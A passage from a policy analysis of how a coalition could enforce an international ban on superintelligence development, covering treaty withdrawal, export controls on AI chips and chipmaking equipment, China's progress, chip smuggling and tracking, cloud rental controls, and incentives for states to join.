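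Frontier training runs are growing so fast that a wait of seven years, as with the Kyoto Protocol, would probably be far too long. States could reduce the harm from delay by starting some of the work early. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence in which the United States and China first share information, then notify each other of large training runs and test ways of verifying how chips are used before a formal ban begins. Other countries could declare their data centres during the same period. These steps would not stop anyone from training, but inspectors would know where many of the chips were when the ban took effect.

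### Leaving the agreement

Entry rules don't cover withdrawal. Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a party withdraw on 12 months' notice, but only if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the agreement's subject have put its supreme interests in danger. The wording follows older treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar test with 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice.

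Scher and colleagues say the duty to surrender or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during that year, under the coalition's supervision, goes further than any withdrawal clause they could readily find. The duty has to apply while the state is still a member because, as Barrett notes in his 2000 article, a state that has withdrawn with proper notice no longer has to comply with a treaty.

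Whether a state would comply probably depends on why it is leaving. A government that objects to the cost of inspections, or has quarrelled with the council, might give up its chips to avoid sanctions or an attack. One that wants to build superintelligence probably would not. If it expelled the inspectors on the first day, a country with 35,000 H100-equivalents could complete about four training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 12 months. A data centre full of working chips would be much easier to put to quick use than North Korea's facilities were when it left the nuclear treaty.

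The clause could still be useful as a warning, because a state that gives notice and then refuses to ship any chips reveals a good deal about its plans. But Article XV sets no deadlines within the 12 months, so a government could promise to do everything in the final week. A schedule that required inspectors to disable the largest clusters within days would expose a dishonest departure much sooner.

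In Barrett's model, members stay because the agreement collapses if they leave. That threat works poorly for a ban on superintelligence. If a state leaves, members who think superintelligence would kill them have little to gain by building their own, so the departing state may doubt that they would. If they did, the result would be the race the ban was meant to prevent. A milder version of this happened with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia said it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either. Instead of the threat of collapse, the MIRI draft relies on the continuing threat of Protective Action.

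Scher and colleagues also list ways to make departure physically harder, though their draft adopts none of them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could have locks that need regular approval from several countries, so a departing state's chips would stop working when the others withheld approval. Or members could put important data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them.

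The locks look the most promising because they would work if the coalition simply did nothing. But they would not cover chips already in use, and Scher and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined government. Switches would require great trust between the two governments, since either could use one in an unrelated crisis. Moving data centres abroad needs no new technology, but it would make the host country's loyalty to the agreement much more important.

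## Cutting off new AI chips and chipmaking machines

Whatever the entry rules are, some capable states will probably stay out. The coalition's easiest way to hold them back is to stop selling them hardware. This could work because no country can currently make an advanced AI chip on its own. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. The main test of this approach so far has been the US-led export controls on China since 2022. China has more money, engineers and factories than almost any other likely holdout, so its results are roughly the best that a state under these controls could achieve.

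### The steps in making an AI chip

American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips. A factory then prints the design onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, by projecting patterns of light onto it, a process known as lithography. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, which fit more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) into the same area. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML depends on suppliers including Zeiss in Germany for mirrors and an American subsidiary for light sources.

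Older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with the best of these, called immersion machines, if it prints each layer in several passes, but the extra passes slow production and raise costs.

Between printing steps, other machines coat, etch and inspect the wafer. Most of them come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese firms also dominate the market for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that printing requires. In 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea, and Korean companies spent years trying to reduce their dependence on Japan.

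TSMC, which dominates this work, makes AI processors in only a couple of plants. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. In the final step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and memory side by side on a silicon base that connects them with thousands of tiny wires.

The next table compares the leaders with China. Most figures come from Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei, James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), and the ChinaTechNews article *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The waits in the last column are rough estimates.

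| Stage | Leaders in 2026 | China in 2026 | Likely wait for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other US firms | Three to four years behind | A few years |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | A prototype that has made no chips | More than ten years |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, 98.7% | First five machines on trial | Ten years or more |
| Advanced photoresist | Japanese firms, most of the supply | Mostly imports | Several years |
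| Fabrication | TSMC, nearly all leading AI chips | Half as many transistors in the same area | About five years with foreign machines |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly all | Two generations behind | Five years or more |
| Packaging | TSMC | Several large, experienced firms | A few years |

The EUV estimate is based on China's experience. China lost access to ASML's EUV machines in 2019, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. The fabrication estimate is based on Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker that started in 2022 with IBM's technology and access to ASML's machines, and planned to begin mass production in 2027. A holdout without China's industry or Japan's access to foreign technology would take longer. Mastering one stage would not help it much, because making a chip requires all of them.

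### How governments block a sale

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it ships a listed product. Regulators announce in advance whether they will refuse nearly all applications, which is called a presumption of denial, or judge each one individually, which is called case-by-case review. US regulators decide which chips need a licence by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). It gets the same score for 8-bit arithmetic, so a company cannot avoid the licence requirement by quoting a chip's speed in a different format.

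A rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss most AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. American regulators therefore also use the foreign direct product rule, under which they claim authority over certain foreign goods if the producer used American technology or machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so TSMC needs Washington's permission to make an advanced AI chip for Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, extended this authority over chipmaking equipment and advanced computing products in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).

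Regulators can also hamper a factory that already has its machines. Chipmaking equipment needs constant maintenance, spare parts and software updates, much of which only the manufacturer can provide. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from some Chinese plants within days of the October 2022 controls. A year later the US government refined the rules to stop American companies from supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has still kept making advanced chips, so losing some servicing is not enough to shut down a determined company.

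Article VI of the MIRI draft would apply the same kind of licensing worldwide. Sales to non-parties would face a presumption of denial, while transfers of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval. Chipmaking machines would get closer scrutiny than chips, even between parties. The version of the text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives them no presumption of approval, and regulators would have to consider whether the buyer might divert a machine or leave the treaty. An international agency would monitor the plants that make or package processors and high-bandwidth memory, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

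The article covers much more than AI. It would also require authorisation to sell non-parties any chip from the 28-nanometre generation or newer, or the machines to make one. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations, and today's best AI chips are at about 3 to 5.) That includes the main processor in nearly every modern phone and laptop, so a non-party with no interest in AI would still need the coalition's permission to import them. The definition of chipmaking equipment includes packaging machines, many of which American controls leave out. It does not mention spare parts, servicing or materials such as photoresist, and negotiators would need to add them.

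### Four years of changing rules

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded by selling China a modified chip, the H800, that fell just under the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later, and a companion rule extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes.

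Chinese firms could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until the end of 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks in the last few months before the restrictions took effect. Huawei had also used a shell company to buy about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC. These stockpiles kept Huawei's production going for roughly two years. A ban on superintelligence would take much longer to negotiate than an American regulation takes to write, so every likely holdout would have time to stockpile. To prevent this, suppliers would need to freeze exports when serious negotiations began.

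The US government reversed course in December 2025 and decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which had been above the limits. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, opposed the decision, arguing that the H200 was far better for training AI than anything else available in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January, moving applications for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its US sales, and an American laboratory had to test the chips before export.

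Some members of Congress want to make such reversals harder. In April, senators of both parties introduced a bill that would write into law the ban on selling the most capable chips to adversaries (*Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

The administration tightened the rules on 16 November 2026. American companies now need licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Commerce Secretary sees an unusually high risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on. The rule also restricts exports to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to companies from embargoed countries such as China. It came days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export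 Restrictions On China* (2026) describes open disagreement in the administration over how to regulate these chip sales.

None of these changes needed a vote in Congress or the consent of an ally. A majority of the coalition's council could weaken the MIRI draft's presumption of denial in the same way if it wanted to please an important customer.

### How far the controls slowed China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Epoch AI puts their combined capacity at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The newest model, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the four-year-old H100. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates one version of the 950 higher, between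 the H100 and the newer H200. That rating probably reflects the 950's ability to do 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 was not designed for.

Memory holds Huawei back more than processors do. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated, in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, about three times what Huawei would need to make Ascend processors in the millions. Epoch AI breaks down this year's output by the memory in each chip:

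| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only about a sixth of the chips use HBM made in China. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives a more optimistic estimate of what Chinese memory makers could supply, enough HBM for about 600,000 H100-class chips in 2026 across all designers, but describes its estimates as highly uncertain. Both analyses predict that supply will fall far short of demand. Huawei admits this too, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

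Huawei's chips are also harder to use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips. The failure reflects immature software as much as export controls, and Huawei can improve its software without importing anything.

China is furthest behind in EUV. Its prototype had not made a chip by August 2026, and Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the gap was still wide in October. Epoch AI expects that without EUV, SMIC will remain at the 5-to-7-nanometre level until at least 2030.

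### Whether the controls sped up self-sufficiency

Foreign suppliers' share of AI servers in China will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to a forecast by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). TrendForce expects Chinese chipmakers' share to rise from 46% to 56%, with chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves making up most of the rest. It made this forecast five months after the United States reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The renewed access apparently did not restore Nvidia's position, partly because the Chinese government now pushes companies to buy domestic products.

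Chinese toolmakers have advanced too. In July 2026 a Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion DUV machines to chip factories for testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines at commercial scale until the mid-2030s. It is premature to treat the delivery as a refutation, as ChinaTechNews does. James puts Chinese production at five machines a year and ASML's at 130, and a machine in testing may take years to become reliable. Progress in etching and deposition is more convincing, as Chinese firms in those fields now outsell KLA.

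China's ambition is older than the controls. Its government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014. But Chinese AI companies then had little reason to buy inferior local chips, and local toolmakers struggled to win customers that could buy from ASML or Applied Materials. The controls supplied those customers. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the government that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for over 70% self-sufficiency across the industry by 2028, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts. (CSIS is another Washington think tank.)

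The controls have probably both set China back several years in computing power and given it an industry that will be harder to cut off next time. How a coalition should weigh these effects depends on how long it needs the controls to work. The delay is worth a lot if the coalition needs three years to develop better safeguards, but a ban meant to last for decades would eventually have to deal with the industry.

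### What changes when China is inside

The United States wants to stay ahead of China, so it can count it as a success that Huawei's output is only 4% of Nvidia's. A ban has a stricter goal, because a holdout needs only enough chips to build something dangerous. If all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 were used for one training run at 40% of their top speed, they could complete 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit, in about a month. Even if poor software halved their efficiency, the run would take only about two months.

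Cutting off foreign memory completely would not solve the problem either. Based on Epoch AI's breakdown, Huawei could still make about 990,000 chips this year with Chinese memory, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. Three-quarters of the Huawei chips would have slow memory, making them better suited to running models than training them, but this would only modestly hinder a government set on building superintelligence.

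The chokepoint also gets weaker every year. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and around 1 million in 2028. Under what Epoch AI calls optimistic assumptions, it could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030. Nvidia would still produce several times more, but 12 million H100-equivalents, one year of Huawei's production, could complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP in under a month. Once China had met its own demand, it could also supply other holdouts, and the coalition would lose control of the market.

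China is the strongest alternative to the American-led chip supply chain, and as a coalition member it would be bound by the same rules as everyone else. No other country outside that supply chain has a comparable set of chip designers, factories, memory makers and toolmakers. Russia, India or Saudi Arabia would have to build its own while every experienced supplier opposed the effort. MIRI's "virtually impossible" therefore seems justified for the next decade or so if it refers to new state-of-the-art chips, but it does not cover chips that holdouts already own, rent or smuggle.

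One of the suppliers could refuse to join. If the Netherlands stayed out, for instance, ASML could in principle sell to anyone. But it could not build EUV machines for long without German mirrors and American light sources, and an outsider that bought a machine would still need the rest of the chipmaking supply chain. The coalition would also be less vulnerable to retaliation than the United States is today. American companies need a constant supply of new chips to stay competitive, while a coalition that had banned large training runs could manage with the chips it already had.

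### Rare earths

China also has a chokepoint, because it mines around 70% of the world's rare earths (a group of 17 metals) and refines about 90%. Manufacturers use them in powerful magnets for electric motors, missiles and the moving parts of lithography machines, and chip factories use them in polishing compounds.

In April 2025, during a trade dispute, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, shortages interrupted production at some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan. In October, China announced a much broader system that would have covered foreign-made products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This system closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule.

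China soon used its own chokepoint to get the United States to loosen export controls. At the end of October the two governments agreed to a truce, under which China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended until November 2026 a rule that had extended export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

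A coalition without China would have to expect the same pressure on its members, particularly Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, whose industries need rare-earth magnets. They could reduce their dependence only slowly. China cut shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and more than a decade later Japan still bought over half of its rare earths from China. If China joined, the coalition could withhold rare earths too. That would be a useful threat against an industrial holdout such as Japan or Germany, but would hardly matter to a country that imports finished chips and puts them in a data centre.

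### Suppliers with reasons to keep selling

Every supplier state loses income when it refuses to sell. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. When news of the Chinese immersion machines broke in July 2026, ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day, presumably because investors expected it to lose Chinese customers.

Companies are keen to sell whatever the rules still allow. Besi, a Dutch firm that makes machines for bonding chips together, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Export controls don't cover this kind of machine, which Huawei needs for its plan to make up for its lack of EUV by stacking processors. Uneven rules also shift sales from one ally to another. According to Epoch AI, controls cover the machines that the American firm Lam Research sells for etching connections between stacked chips, but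 not Tokyo Electron's.

South Korea and Taiwan have similar conflicts of interest. Samsung made much of the memory that Chinese firms stockpiled in 2024, and China could penalise the large factories that Samsung and SK Hynix own there. TSMC has less to lose in China because American customers buy most of its advanced output. Taiwan also depends on the United States for its defence.

A government has little reason to restrict its exports if it suspects its neighbours will sell anyway. American regulations reflect this by allowing case-by-case review when an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job as a controlled one. Article VI would remove much of the problem among members by binding them all to the same list.

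China's membership would also ease the commercial pressure on suppliers, because they could sell to the largest customer otherwise forbidden to them, as long as the coalition approved the sales. The remaining holdouts would be smaller markets, though some would still be tempting. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, for example, plans to install 600,000 chips, which would be worth about $24 billion at $40,000 each. A ban would also shrink the legal market for AI chips by outlawing the largest training runs, so suppliers would be turning down orders from holdouts while their other customers were buying less.

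## Dealing with chips already abroad, smuggled or rented

Chips already delivered keep working after sales stop. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips matter even though new production soon far exceeds the old stock, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total. A coalition would therefore have to deal with old chips as well as new ones, including those that holdouts smuggle in or rent.

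### How many chips are outside

At the end of 2025, 3.6 million H100-equivalents were outside the United States and China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe holds roughly 5% of the world's AI computing, which would be about a million of them. Much of Europe would probably join the ban early. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia might hold between a quarter and a half of the remaining 2.6 million, though this is a guess. That would leave 1.3 to 2 million in states that might stay out. At the recent pace of sales, that number has probably more than doubled since.

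The stock of chips abroad could grow much further. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more, which add up to 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. The total is 16 gigawatts, over half the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the start of 2026. Many of these projects may never open, but any that open before a ban would add to the chips the coalition has to deal with.

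Some of the chips already abroad belong to American cloud companies. The US government could order these companies to switch off their foreign data centres or admit inspectors. This would be the easiest step, provided the order came before a host government seized the buildings.

### Buying, leasing, withholding parts and waiting

The coalition could offer to buy chips that belong to a holdout or its companies. A GB300 costs $40,000, or about $16,000 per H100-equivalent, and an H100 cost $34,000 when it was new. A million H100-equivalents would therefore cost $16–34 billion, or 2–5% of what American technology companies are spending on computing this year.

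Owners' reluctance to sell is a bigger obstacle to a buy-back than money. An owner who cannot get replacements may ask for far more than the market price, and a government set on building superintelligence will not sell at all. News of a buy-back could also tempt dealers to stockpile chips, so the coalition should pay only for those delivered before a cut-off date. A buy-back would work best with a country that bought its chips as an investment and would rather have the money.

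Leasing would let such a country keep using its data centre. The coalition would own the chips, leave them in place and station inspectors there. The lease could also require a restriction that Scher and Thiergart consider promising, in which chips are divided into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but very slow connections to everything else. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but the host could not efficiently combine groups for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. If the host later expelled the inspectors, it could presumably restore the fast connections, so the arrangement would give the coalition some warning but not permanent safety.

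Suppliers can withhold software and spare parts without the chip owners' consent. Withholding software would have less effect, because chips keep running without updates. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse new firmware (a chip's built-in software) to avoid controls. A shortage of power supplies, pumps and network parts would do more harm, though technicians could take working parts from broken machines.

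The coalition could also wait for the chips to wear out. Suppose a holdout has 100,000 H100-equivalents when sales stop and can't replace any of them. The failure rates below are assumptions. The lowest might suit a well-run site with plenty of spares, and the highest might suit a site with no spares left.

| Chips failing each year | Left after 3 years | Left after 6 years | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run after 6 years |
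|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86,000 | 74,000 | 40 days |
| 10% | 73,000 | 53,000 | 55 days |
| 25% | 42,000 | 18,000 | Over 5 months |

Even at the highest rate, the holdout could complete a large run six years later. A leading chip typically spends 3.9 years in frontier training, but that figure does not show how long the chip physically lasts.

Better training methods could also offset the wear. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate suggested earlier for a medium-sized country working alone, they would be about 11 times as efficient after six years. The 53,000 surviving chips in the middle row could then do what 600,000 can do today. Wear would cancel out this gain only if a third of the chips failed every year. Waiting for the chips to wear out is therefore a poor plan unless the coalition can also keep new research away from the holdout.

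### How many chips smugglers move

Most of the evidence on smuggling concerns China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of its total computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips in known cases of alleged diversion, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. It also estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), which gave a median of 700,000.

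These results are fairly close, but the inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. CNAS (2025) earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is similar, but it borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

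Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is very large.

In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Malaysia, Vietnam and India. They were worth only $13.4 million in total, which suggests that little of the trade appears in public records.

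American prosecutors have brought much larger cases. In March 2026 the authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and accused him and two colleagues of diverting servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* puts the servers' value at $2.5 billion and says the group allegedly used forged documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. If the charges hold up, this would be the largest export control violation in US history, according to Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. The indictment says servers worth $510 million reached China, but Epoch AI infers the true figure was at least half of the $2.5 billion. Days later, the authorities arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million.

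Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor smuggling to China in the year to May 2026. More than half came from one settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking machines, so the sums recovered from chip smugglers seem small compared with the trade in smuggled chips.

A smaller holdout would need far fewer chips than China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The price suggests they were roughly H100-class. If so, the chips from this one deal could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a year.

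If China joined the ban, smugglers would lose their biggest market. Reselling controlled chips is legal in China today, and a Chinese government that took the ban seriously would have to outlaw it. But the chips already smuggled into China could then become a source for others. One per cent of those chips, by Epoch AI's median estimate, would be 6,600 H100-equivalents, not much less than the Russian deal.

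### Chips that report where they are

Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the final user, so a seller may not know where they end up. Several American lawmakers therefore want exporters to keep checking after the sale.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews one of the researchers behind a study of such checks at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several ways for a chip to establish its own location. Only physical inspections and a method based on response times met their standards, which included accuracy and security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than the response-time method.

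The method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. The weak point is the secret key that identifies each chip, because anyone who extracted it could use a different machine to reply in the chip's place.

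The proposed Chip Security Act would require checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that it permits "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. The department could also settle for inventory monitoring, which CSET's researchers consider insecure.

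The bill is close to passing. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century, but as of early December this one was not yet law.

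The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told a sponsor of the bill that it could meet them. Nvidia has since announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install software that can track its chips for government audits. Some form of tracking therefore seems practical.

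Location checks would help a coalition most in countries that cooperate. If chips in Malaysia stopped replying, the Malaysian authorities could visit the site the same week. A holdout would block the signals, and the coalition would learn that the chips were missing but not where they were.

### Renting instead of owning

Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

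In March 2025, four Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

Fortune (2025), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*'s story, reported that Malaysia was checking whether this had got around American controls. No chip had crossed a border, and renting chips abroad has generally been legal for Chinese customers, subject to some restrictions on who they are and what they do. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimates. The American licensing rule of November 2026 covers part of this gap, and the defence bill would cover more.

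A holdout with no chips could rent a thousand H100s and exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in a month. Cloud companies in member states would therefore have to identify their customers, including the owners of any company that places an order. They would also have to share information with each other, since a customer could otherwise split a large job among several of them.

Identity checks will miss some well-disguised customers, so cloud companies would also need to monitor what their chips are used for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements such as power consumption can reliably distinguish training from other work when a capable state is trying to hide it. They suggest more demanding checks, in which a data centre records what its chips do and a verifier re-runs a sample of the jobs to confirm the records. Cloud companies could also rent out only small, poorly connected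 groups of chips by default, and reserve large clusters for customers who accept inspection.

Rental should be easier to control than smuggling, because the cloud company keeps the hardware and can cut a customer off at any time. Control is harder when the company is in another non-participating country. The coalition could refuse to sell it chips unless it agreed to check its customers, but would have little leverage over a company that already had all the chips it wanted.

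### Finding a data centre without inspectors

A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs 100 megawatts of electricity, roughly what 170,000 New Yorkers use, based on a comparison in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

A site that big needs a substation and heavy power lines, and nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Satellites can photograph the construction and the cooling equipment, and infrared sensors may pick up the heat. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a known site's capacity. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

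A site with 10,000 chips would use as much power as a town of 17,000 people, but a government could put it inside a factory or military base that already has a large power supply. Analysts might notice the extra load without being able to tell what it was for. A government could also spread the chips over several smaller sites, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from manufacture onwards than search for secret data centres.

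Purchase records make this possible, since chipmakers know how many chips they have sold and to whom. But the accounts would have to be almost complete. If the coalition located 99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide, the missing 1% would be 200,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Some missing chips may also be sitting unused. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026. Stored chips use no power and give off no heat, so the coalition could find them only through paperwork or an informant.

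Scher and colleagues list whistleblowers and intelligence agencies among the ways to locate chips. A large data centre takes hundreds of people to build and run, and any of them might talk. But informants may matter most for small programmes, because a thousand chips could fit in an ordinary building, use about a megawatt and need only a small staff. Such a cluster would take eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so it is not much of a threat with present methods. However, it could push a downloaded model past the draft's limit on further training in three days, and the coalition would probably never know unless someone told it.

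## Offering states reasons to join

Export controls weaken a holdout but give it little reason to sign, so the MIRI Technical Governance Team wants the coalition to offer rewards too. The main reward is access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. The coalition would also give poorer members technical help and pay part of their costs.

### What a coalition could offer

The biggest reward for joining under the MIRI draft is permission to own or operate large clusters of AI chips. Only parties may do so, and they may keep using the chips for approved work as long as inspectors can check it. Scher and colleagues count it as a benefit that members could make and hold chips without other states moving to stop them, though a sceptic might call that the withdrawal of a threat. Still, the right to run its data centres legally and buy replacement chips would be worth billions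 of dollars to a country like Saudi Arabia.

The council's members would fund the regular budget, so at first only the United States and China would pay. But the draft gives member states no right to use each other's AI models without the owner's consent. Non-members could also still rent supervised chips in member states, since Scher and colleagues treat a ban on such rentals as optional. A state that can rent the same chips either way gains little by joining, so the coalition would probably have to reserve cloud access for members.

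Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide what states could share into the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. A coalition could add protection and a say in decisions. These offers would appeal to different governments:

| Offer | Whom it might move | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised computing | Gulf states and other hosts of data centres | The host could seize the chips |
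| Approved AI models | States that want AI services but not an industry | The supplier can cut them off |
| Shared revenue | Poor states, and investors in data centres | Donors often break such promises |
| Technical aid | Small states worried about the cost of monitoring | Little use against capable holdouts |
| Security guarantees | States afraid of a rival's AI or army | Hard to believe |
| A voice in the council | France, Britain, India | More vetoes, slower decisions |

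Some of this would be cheap. One per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $3–7 billion at the chip prices given earlier. That is at most about 1% of what American technology companies are spending on computing this year.

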